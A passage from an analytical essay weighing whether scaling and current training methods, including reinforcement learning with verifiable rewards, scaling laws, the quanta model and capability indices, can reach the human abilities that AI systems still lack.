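The main contrary result of 2025 came from ProRL, a recipe with many more training steps and a wider range of tasks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL paper reported lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaus on others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation. Models often stay so close to their starting point during this training that a straight-line approximation describes the change well, and only long training on unfamiliar tasks moves them further.

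However, the 1.5-billion-weight model from the ProRL work did poorly on an outside test, *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025). The test consists of high-school competition problems that small models had failed in 1,024 attempts. It was a harsh test, since a 7-billion-weight model had already failed every problem 16 times. Competition mathematics is also a familiar kind of task, where ProRL's claims were weaker. The researchers kept only problems that o4-mini or GPT-5 Mini, two stronger OpenAI models, could answer within two tries, so the problems were within reach of larger systems of broadly the same type.

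#### What 2026 added

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, repeated the measurement on a model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that a discovery phase is followed by a sharpening phase. Some of the early rise may only reflect the model learning the expected answer format, because base models often give answers in a form that the checking program rejects.

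*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the best account of why the crossing appears. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. The paper tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during ordinary training. A larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell even though the model had learned to solve new ones.

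They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. They could learn from these problems because they gave every failed attempt a score of −1 instead of comparing it with its group. Training made wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for all other answers, including right ones. So the dead end that Cai and colleagues describe depends partly on how the method scores failed attempts. But the gains were modest. A refined version of the method raised the number of problems solved on a 30-problem exam from 16 to 19 and barely changed pass@256 on three other tests.

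Cai and colleagues got a larger effect by adding hints. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five base models rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with plain reinforcement learning. The teacher supplied the new ideas, so the result is stronger evidence of how little outside help is needed than of what reinforcement learning can find alone.

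Tool use may be different, since an agent gets new information as it works. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 questions that need one search after another, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. The comparison with a model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training problems is more convincing, because the reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed one that the imitator solved.

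Other work still finds only sharpening. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how the network represented arithmetic errors. In the practitioners' report *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, although ProRL's supporters say that training goes beyond sharpening when the run is longer and the recipe broader.

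*Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls the question ill-posed in the abstract, and this seems right. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so "cannot solve" always means "solves too rarely to notice". For example, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time will complete the task once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time, which should count as gaining an ability. Mastering the steps isn't always enough, however. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning helped only models that already produced an occasional complete solution, and practice at combining the steps was one way to get models to that point.

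Reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to solve problems it never solved before, but it can make rare successes reliable, and developers have several ways to raise the initial success rate. A fall in pass@256 in a small model is therefore poor evidence of a limit on current methods as a whole.

### A strong and a weak reading

The five criteria suggest a strong and a weak version of the mechanism claim. In the strong version, current methods cannot reach some human abilities at any scale anyone could build. Reaching them requires either a system that computes something a transformer with chain of thought and tools cannot, or a learning rule other than gradient descent. In the weak version, we can keep transformers and gradient descent, but reaching human level at a practical cost requires adding something today's systems lack: a new kind of signal, a new place or time to store information,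 or a better scaling exponent.

More computing power, more data, longer reinforcement learning and a better harness do not support either reading. A model that keeps updating its weights while in use would support the weak reading, and so would a world model trained by gradient descent on a new kind of feedback. Mineault and colleagues' work is a borderline case, because their recordings of people thinking aloud look like more data, but their brain recordings could count as a new training signal.

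If even one system built with current methods matches people at an ability, the strong reading is false for that ability. A system's failure doesn't confirm the strong reading, because the system may have been too small, badly trained or run in a poor harness. Confirming it would take a proof, or a long plateau that persists as scale, data and feedback all improve. The weak reading is harder to refute, since its defenders can always say that current methods still cost too much. It becomes more plausible if progress on an ability stalls under current methods and resumes once someone adds the missing part, and less plausible each time ordinary improvements close the gap first.

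## Whether the abilities left over are harder than those already reached

The claim that the remaining abilities are harder can mean at least four things. An ability can be called hard because most people need years to acquire it, because natural selection took a very long time to produce it, because training it takes a lot of data and computing power, or because a learner seldom finds out whether an attempt was any good.

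| Ability | Effort for people | Time evolution spent on it | Data and computing power | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying twenty-digit numbers | High | None: a by-product of other abilities | Almost none for an ordinary program | Instant and exact |
| Recognising objects in photographs | None | Hundreds of millions of years | Moderate | Exact, once people have labelled the photographs |
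| Proving a new theorem | Beyond most people | Very little | Very large | Exact, if a program checks the proof |
| Arguing a case in court | Years of training | Very little | Large | Slow, rare and open to dispute |

Object recognition is the easiest of the four abilities for people, but it took evolution the longest to produce. The network that made the breakthrough in 2012 learned from roughly a million labelled images (Marcus, 2018, *Deep Learning*). Proving theorems and arguing in court have similar entries in every column of the table except the last.

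Only the last two meanings bear directly on the difficulty claim, which is about the resources researchers need. The other two are at best clues to this, and when an ability evolved is a doubtful clue. Eyes, for example, may have evolved early because sight helped early animals, regardless of how hard eyes were to evolve.

### The selection argument

One argument that the remaining abilities are harder does not depend on experiments. Some abilities take more resources to reach than others, and researchers with growing budgets reach the less demanding ones first. The abilities they haven't reached must therefore take more resources than those they have.

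Suppose there are 100 abilities whose costs in computing power spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude. The first takes 10^0.1 units, the second 10^0.2, and so on up to 10^10 for the hundredth. A budget of 10^6 reaches 60 of them. The median reached ability costs about 10^3 units and the median remaining one about 10^8, or 100,000 times as much. Yet the next tenfold increase in the budget will bring ten more abilities, exactly as each of the previous six did. If budgets grow tenfold every three years, the first 60 abilities take 18 years and the other 40 take 12. (The steady pace does require budgets to keep multiplying. If they grew by a fixed amount each year, each batch of ten would take ten times as long as the one before.)

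In another hypothetical case, the abilities form two clusters according to the resources they require. Sixty are spread evenly over the first four orders of magnitude, none fall in the next four, and the other 40 fall in the last two.

| Budget | Reached, even spread | Reached, two humps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 20 | 30 |
| 10^4 | 40 | 60 |
| 10^6 | 60 | 60 |
| 10^8 | 80 | 60 |
| 10^9 | 90 | 80 |
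| 10^10 | 100 | 100 |

At a budget of 10^6, researchers in both worlds have reached 60 abilities, and the 40 that remain are harder. In the second world, they will reach no more until the budget grows another hundredfold. They could not have predicted this from the first 60, which they reached at a steady rate of 15 per tenfold increase.

The selection argument proves the difficulty claim only in a weak sense. The remaining abilities take more computing power than those researchers have reached, but this was also true when they had reached ten abilities and will still be true when one is left, so the argument doesn't show how quickly they will reach the rest. It also has no bearing on the mechanism claim. In both worlds, researchers would eventually reach every ability, including those beyond the wall, with more computing power alone. A new mechanism would be necessary only if some ability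 required more computing power than people could ever supply, and the argument gives no reason to think any does.

The assumption that researchers reach the easiest abilities first is doubtful, because they work on what is interesting, profitable or well supplied with data. Some of the remaining abilities may be easy but neglected.

Within a single training run, though, abilities appear in a fairly stable order that nobody chose. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave 91 small tasks to models of up to 13 billion weights at about 20 points during pretraining. The models learned copying early, then changes of letter case, then word forms, then translation, with multi-step tasks mostly at the end. Across 45 pairs of models, some trained on very different data, the average rank correlation between the orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical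 order. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model neared its own best score, instead of a fixed score. Networks seem to share a scale of difficulty, at least for simple skills.

### Skills as quanta

A well-known theory explains where such a scale might come from. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some are useful all the time, such as closing an open bracket, and others hardly ever. If k is a quantum's place on the list, from most to least used, the share of predictions that need it is

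pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α sets how quickly use falls off and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes extra errors on predictions that need any of the others. If each missing quantum adds the same amount of error when it is needed, the avoidable error is proportional to the sum of pₖ over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The error therefore follows a smooth scaling law even though the network learns each quantum suddenly.

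To get from skills to data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum after seeing some threshold number of examples, τ. A dataset of D examples contains about D × pₖ that use quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives

- number of quanta learned: n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))
- avoidable error: ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The measured value of α is about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies the number of skills learned by 100^(1/1.083), or about 70. Avoidable error falls by only 30%, because the rarest new skills come up a hundred times less often than the rarest old ones.

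In this model, the skills left over are harder only because they are rarer in the data. They needn't be more complicated or require a different kind of network. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the number of skills learned by about eight, so each increase adds more skills than the last. How much these gains matter depends on what people want the model for, since a skill that hardly affects average text, such as diagnosing a rare disease, may be very valuable. Developers can also make a rare skill common by adding examples of it. But if a skill never appears in the data, more of the same data will never teach it. The unrecorded thinking that Mineault and colleagues describe would be close to that case.

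The evidence for the model is good on artificial data but thin on language. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 small puzzles, some much more frequent than others. Solving each puzzle meant telling whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average error fell smoothly. For language, they sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same weights. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result would also fit many other theories. On most words, the error fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They attribute this to most words needing many quanta, but say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete.

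Later work has challenged details of the quanta model. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. The models' errors followed a power law even though neither the walks nor the network contained one. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not evidence that skills have power-law frequencies. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how much extra training steps help. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the model as a special case of a broader theory in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

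Some rival explanations don't start from a list of skills. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu attributes part of a model's error to having far more features to represent than dimensions to keep them apart. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from two measurable properties of language.

Skills also depend loosely on one another, which the original model ignores. Liu and colleagues built some of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both.

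The idea has still proved useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained many times on the same fixed stock of text, as developers may have to do when fresh text runs short. The standard formula adds one error term for model size and another for data, which implies that a shortage of data hurts all models equally. In the experiments, it hurt large models more. A formula inspired by quanta, in which size and data limit each other, fitted the results much better. The 70-fold figure above is best taken as an illustration that the number of skills and the average error can change at very different rates.

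### Moravec's paradox

If rarity in the data makes tasks hard for networks, a task's difficulty for people should be a poor guide to its difficulty for networks. The best-known rule of thumb, Moravec's paradox, goes further and holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers but not a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought this was because perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, whereas reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and seems difficult only because people are new to it. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* separates today's broader version from Moravec's original claim, which was about how much computation each kind of task needs.

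*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the broad version of Moravec's paradox, and that the pattern comes from researchers' choice of problems. According to the essay, researchers are not interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs, so they work on tasks where the two differ. If 400 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy and hard, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would be uncorrelated. Removing the two groups on which people and machines agree would change the correlation to −1.

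The essay also gives computer vision as a counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had not been using graphics chips to run them. Progress on an ability that had seemed to require a different kind of method therefore depended largely on hardware.

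This refutes the paradox as a general law, but not the narrower observation behind it. Machines beat the world chess champion long before they could tidy a room, and robots still do well mainly on basic tasks. The essay suggests that machines reason easily in closed domains with fixed rules and answers that can be checked quickly, and much less easily in law or medicine. The near-perfect scores in advanced mathematics fit that explanation well. They also suggest that poor feedback predicts which abilities remain better than how much effort a task takes humans or how long ago the ability evolved.

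### Arguing from the record

Forecasters often extrapolate from past progress without asking what makes abilities hard. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the "first step fallacy" in the 1960s, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Early success doesn't show how far the same methods can go, so calling it a first step assumes that they lead all the way to the goal. Researchers in the two-humped world would make this mistake if they concluded from 60 successes that the sixty-first would follow.

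Hubert Dreyfus thought AI in the 1960s was bound to fail because it relied on explicit rules and features. He and his brother Stuart contrast this logical school with a second one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. The second school eventually produced deep learning. So the sceptics were right at least once that the methods of the day would stall, and the field moved on by adopting a qualitatively different method.

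Optimists now make the opposite induction. They argue that critics of deep learning have so often named something networks could not do, shortly before networks did it, that nobody should trust the next such warning. In a typical example, *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, which Marcus co-wrote soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, reports that the language model BERT could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Six years later, that question is no longer a useful test. In late 2025, Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* joked about a traffic jam on the road to Damascus as more holdouts converted, though that is one researcher's impression of how far the mood had shifted.

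The optimists' induction has the same flaw as the one Dreyfus attacked. A run of failed warnings is weaker evidence than it would be if the warnings were a random sample of all the things networks might be unable to do. Networks gained abilities roughly in order of how much computing power each required, and a warning counts as failed only after networks gain the ability in question. Warnings about household robots, for instance, haven't failed yet. In the two-humped world, someone who dismissed every warning would be right 60 times in a row and then wrong while computing power grew ten-thousandfold.

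Partial success is a better guide than either record to how hard the remaining abilities are, because a model that completes a third of a set of tasks is probably not four orders of magnitude away from completing most of them.

### Marcus's ten limits, nine years on

Marcus's January 2018 list of ten limits is the most useful of the old warnings because it was specific and gave examples. The verdicts below are judgements, and other people would rate some of the limits one step higher or lower.

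| Limit in 2018 | An example from Marcus | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People learn "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | Models do this too, but only after pretraining on far more text than anyone could read | Partly overcome |
| Shallow, with little transfer | A program that had mastered an Atari game failed when testers moved the paddle | 99.9% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 | Mostly overcome |
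| No natural way to handle hierarchy | Recurrent networks failed on new combinations of familiar parts | Models write hundreds of lines of nested, working code | Mostly overcome |
| Weak at open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" against "John promised to leave Mary" | Near the ceiling on expert science questions, weaker at guessing what users want | Mostly overcome |
| Opaque | Millions of weights with no readable labels | Researchers can decode some tasks inside smaller models, but no frontier model as a whole | Stands |
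| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Pretraining supplies everyday knowledge | Mostly overcome |
| Can't tell causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Models explain textbook cases, but researchers dispute how they do on new ones | Unsettled |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 season | Search tools fetch new facts, but the weights stay fixed | Partly overcome |
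| Answers can't be fully trusted | Networks mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Some leading models guess at most of the questions they can't answer | Stands |
| Hard to engineer with | No guarantees outside tested conditions | One model adapts to many jobs through plain instructions, still without guarantees | Partly overcome |

Four of the ten limits Marcus listed have mostly gone, and only two still hold as he wrote them. Neither of those two clearly shows a human ability that deep learning lacks. People can't observe the workings of their own brains either, and they also give confident wrong answers, though perhaps less often.

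Marcus traced many of the ten problems to one failure. In 1997 he trained small networks, using only even numbers, to return whatever binary number they received. They handled new even numbers but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so the networks never learned to connect the last input digit to the last output digit. Adding units and layers made no difference. He concluded that networks interpolate among their training examples and can't extrapolate beyond them, and that AGI would therefore need other kinds of solution.

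Today's models easily return 15, but this doesn't refute him, because their training text is full of odd numbers. A wider training set turns many extrapolation problems into interpolation problems. Whether transformers can follow a rule systematically outside their training data is a separate question.

The list is hard to score mainly because the methods changed along with the scores. Marcus was writing about networks that learned mostly from labelled examples, including recurrent networks for language. Developers have since adopted transformers, tool use and other advances. Each counts as a new mechanism by some criteria but not by others, so both sides can claim the result. Marcus had said that deep learning would need supplementing, and he proposed, among other remedies, combining it with systems that manipulate symbols. A model that writes and runs a program is arguably such a combination.

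Marcus was less accurate about another idea. Some researchers wanted to train networks to predict the next frame of a video, which requires no human labels. Marcus thought this was useful but didn't think it brought networks closer to open-ended inference. Pretraining applies the same idea to text, and it did a great deal to overcome networks' limits in open-ended inference.

The record since 2018 counts against the strong reading of the mechanism claim for those four limits, because everything that overcame them still uses layered networks and gradient descent. The weak reading remains open. The worse scaling exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for LSTMs suggests that scaling without new methods would have overcome the limits much more slowly. Training a 2018-style recurrent network on a 2026 budget would test this directly, but it would be very expensive and would produce a worse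 model.

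## Whether more scale would be enough

If larger versions of today's systems could reach every remaining ability at a bearable cost, the mechanism claim would be false on both readings. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as its builders add computing power, weights and data.
2. Lower error brings new abilities.
3. The remaining abilities lie on the same curve as the ones already reached.
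4. People can afford the scale those abilities require.

### Error falls with scale

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average error on new text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training text. E is the error that no model can get below. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart and found that these constants fitted it badly. Their own fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

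The correction affects how to divide a compute budget between weights and text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of text, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. The old constants imply that text should grow faster than weights as budgets rise, but the new ones imply that the two should grow about equally, which Hoffmann and colleagues had also found by two other methods.

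DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and read 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its error is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. Ten times the computing power allows about 3.2 times as many weights and as much text, which lowers the error to 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921. This removes a third of the avoidable error, but the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%. Halving the avoidable error would take about 50 times the computing power.

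Researchers agree more about the shape of the curve than about its slope. A tenfold increase removes 34% of the avoidable error with the corrected constants, 30% with the original ones, and 19% for the much smaller transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Forecasts can still be very accurate within one developer's methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* also finds scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but notes that simple ones sometimes break down.

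OpenAI's latest figures show that pretraining is still improving, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues, but they don't test the law. The company's chief scientist released them in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They use log-perplexity, another name for L. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models, measured on OpenAI's own code. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

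These figures relate error to dates, whereas a scaling law relates it to computing power and data, which OpenAI didn't publish. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation for the sudden fall, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in the Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the test set was small.

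### Whether lower error brings abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that larger language models had but smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. GPT-3, for example, could barely do three-digit arithmetic at most sizes but improved sharply at the largest. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them from a smooth error curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement became smooth.

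Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, it counts as correct only if every token is right, and mistakes are independent. If the error rate per token halves from each model to the next, the scores are as follows.

| Error per token | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 68% | 0.04% |
| 16% | 84% | 3% |
| 8% | 92% | 19% |
| 4% | 96% | 44% |
| 2% | 98% | 67% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% |

On a test of 200 questions, the first model would probably score zero, and someone looking only at that score would think it had no ability. After the error per token is halved three times, the model gets nearly half the answers right. But those three halvings would take more than 100,000 times the computing power if the error per token fell only as fast as avoidable error does in the corrected scaling law.

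Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a score can jump without a sudden change inside the network. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A smooth measure also helps only if somebody knows which one to track, and a task such as arguing a case in court has no agreed answer to check token by token. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's success rate on some coding problems from smaller models, but its technical report also warned that other abilities remained hard to predict. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the 2026 error figures came out that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of error.

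The figures also show that lower pretraining error does not always mean greater ability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had lower error than o3 but scored only 137, according to a table in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal error scored 130, 133 and 140.

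Lower error therefore helps, but it is not the only way to gain new abilities, and it does not reliably predict which ones will come. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly considers pretraining error an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. During the acceleration in 2026, the error of OpenAI's models departed from its earlier trend, while the main capability indices stayed on theirs. METR researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

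### An index built from solved tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available curve on which the remaining abilities might lie. It combines many benchmarks by a method from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from the theory behind school examinations. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

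score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With an illustrative slope of 0.1 per point, a model 14 points above that difficulty scores 80%, and one 20 points below scores 12%. The fitting program finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, in describing Anthropic's own version, that models therefore don't need to take every test.

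Progress on this index looks steady apart from one acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. In September 2026, Epoch put the recent pace at about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The 20-point rise over that year is somewhat above trend.

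The overall steadiness partly obscures differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, as nostalgebraist suspects, then each company's progress sped up once when it added a new training signal, and we can't tell from the index alone whether more accelerations will follow.

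The index provides little information about abilities that no model has. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the formula fits almost equally well at any very high difficulty. With the same slope of 0.1, a model at 174 should score about 0.05% on a benchmark of difficulty 250 and even less on one of difficulty 400. Both scores would normally show up as zero on a 100-question test. Yet at 14 points a year, models would reach 50% on the easier benchmark in about five years and on the harder one in about sixteen. They might never reach 50% on a third benchmark that required something the index doesn't capture, but today's scores on all three would look the same.

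Benchmarks are mostly informative only after models begin to pass them and before models have nearly mastered them. Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Models can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. An index that links many such tests records well what models can now do, but most of its tasks were within models' reach at some point during the period it covers.

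Measuring ability with a single number also assumes that different abilities improve together. This works well when models that are better at mathematics are usually better at coding too. But if no benchmark in the index measures household repairs or learning a job over six months, the index gives no reason to expect those abilities to improve as well. Still, a score of zero is not evidence of a barrier. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation in late 2025, and within a year OpenAI had a model that almost completely solved puzzles of that kind. The premise that the remaining abilities lie on the same curve is an extrapolation that has to be checked for each ability.

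### What the next steps would cost

Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest public estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

Developers may run out of training text before they run out of money. If all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated computation had gone into pretraining at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have produced about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text. Because the text needed at this ratio grows with the square root of computation, a run with about 29 times as much computation would use all of it once. If computation grows 4.3-fold a year, training runs will reach that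 size in a little over two years, which fits the estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that good text will run out later this decade.

The calculation is rough, and the shortage could come sooner. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, note that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio calls for at their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But developers can add to the supply by generating synthetic text with other models, building simulations, or letting agents collect their own experience. Models degenerate if they train repeatedly on their own raw output, but they can use extra computation to improve an answer and then train on the improved version, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own searches in chess. Patel and Han consider how far synthetic data can stretch the supply a crucial open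 question, though they have no particular reason to think synthetic data will fail.

The money needed for each further step depends on three trends. According to *From AGI to ASI*, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms at least 3-fold. Together, these increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about elevenfold a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still increase it tenfold about every 18 months. If algorithms also stopped improving, the next tenfold increase would take nearly six years. Further scaling is therefore affordable despite diminishing returns as long as at least two of these trends continue, but much less so if only hardware improves.

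For a while, scaling reinforcement learning was cheaper than scaling pretraining. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost by only 9%. Once both cost 100, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the later stages of training have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more, so most of this cost advantage has probably gone. Reinforcement learning may still improve models more per dollar than pretraining, but no published scaling law covers frontier models well enough to tell.

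Thinking time is different because users pay for it task by task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of thinking they used in training from models that keep improving well beyond it. With the second kind, a user could spend a million dollars on one theorem even though the developer never spent that much on any task in training. Tillman thinks that this kind of scaling is recent and that better management of context and teams of agents will extend it. It can make an ability available at a high price years before the ability becomes cheap, but models can't compete for jobs that people do for $30 an hour until that happens.

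These figures suggest that a few more orders of magnitude of effective compute are achievable. They don't show that this would be enough for the remaining abilities, because nobody knows how much scale those abilities require.

### How much of the progress was scale

Much of the progress usually credited to scale came from better methods. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That limit is about a ninth of the public estimate for GPT-6 Astra, although Kaplan adds that public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply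 to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so a given index score takes a sixth of the computing power it took a year earlier. Computing power grows 4.3-fold a year, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms would account for 55% of the growth in effective compute. An older estimate of threefold a year would lower their share to 43%. The claim that algorithms dominated therefore holds narrowly on the higher estimate and fails on the lower one. Kaplan's account concerns Anthropic's models, for which the share could well be larger.

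Few of the improvements counted as "algorithms" look like new mechanisms. Patel and Han trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved because developers scraped more of the internet and filtered it more cleverly. These results are consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that one change of architecture mattered most, because that change, the switch to transformers, happened before 2019.

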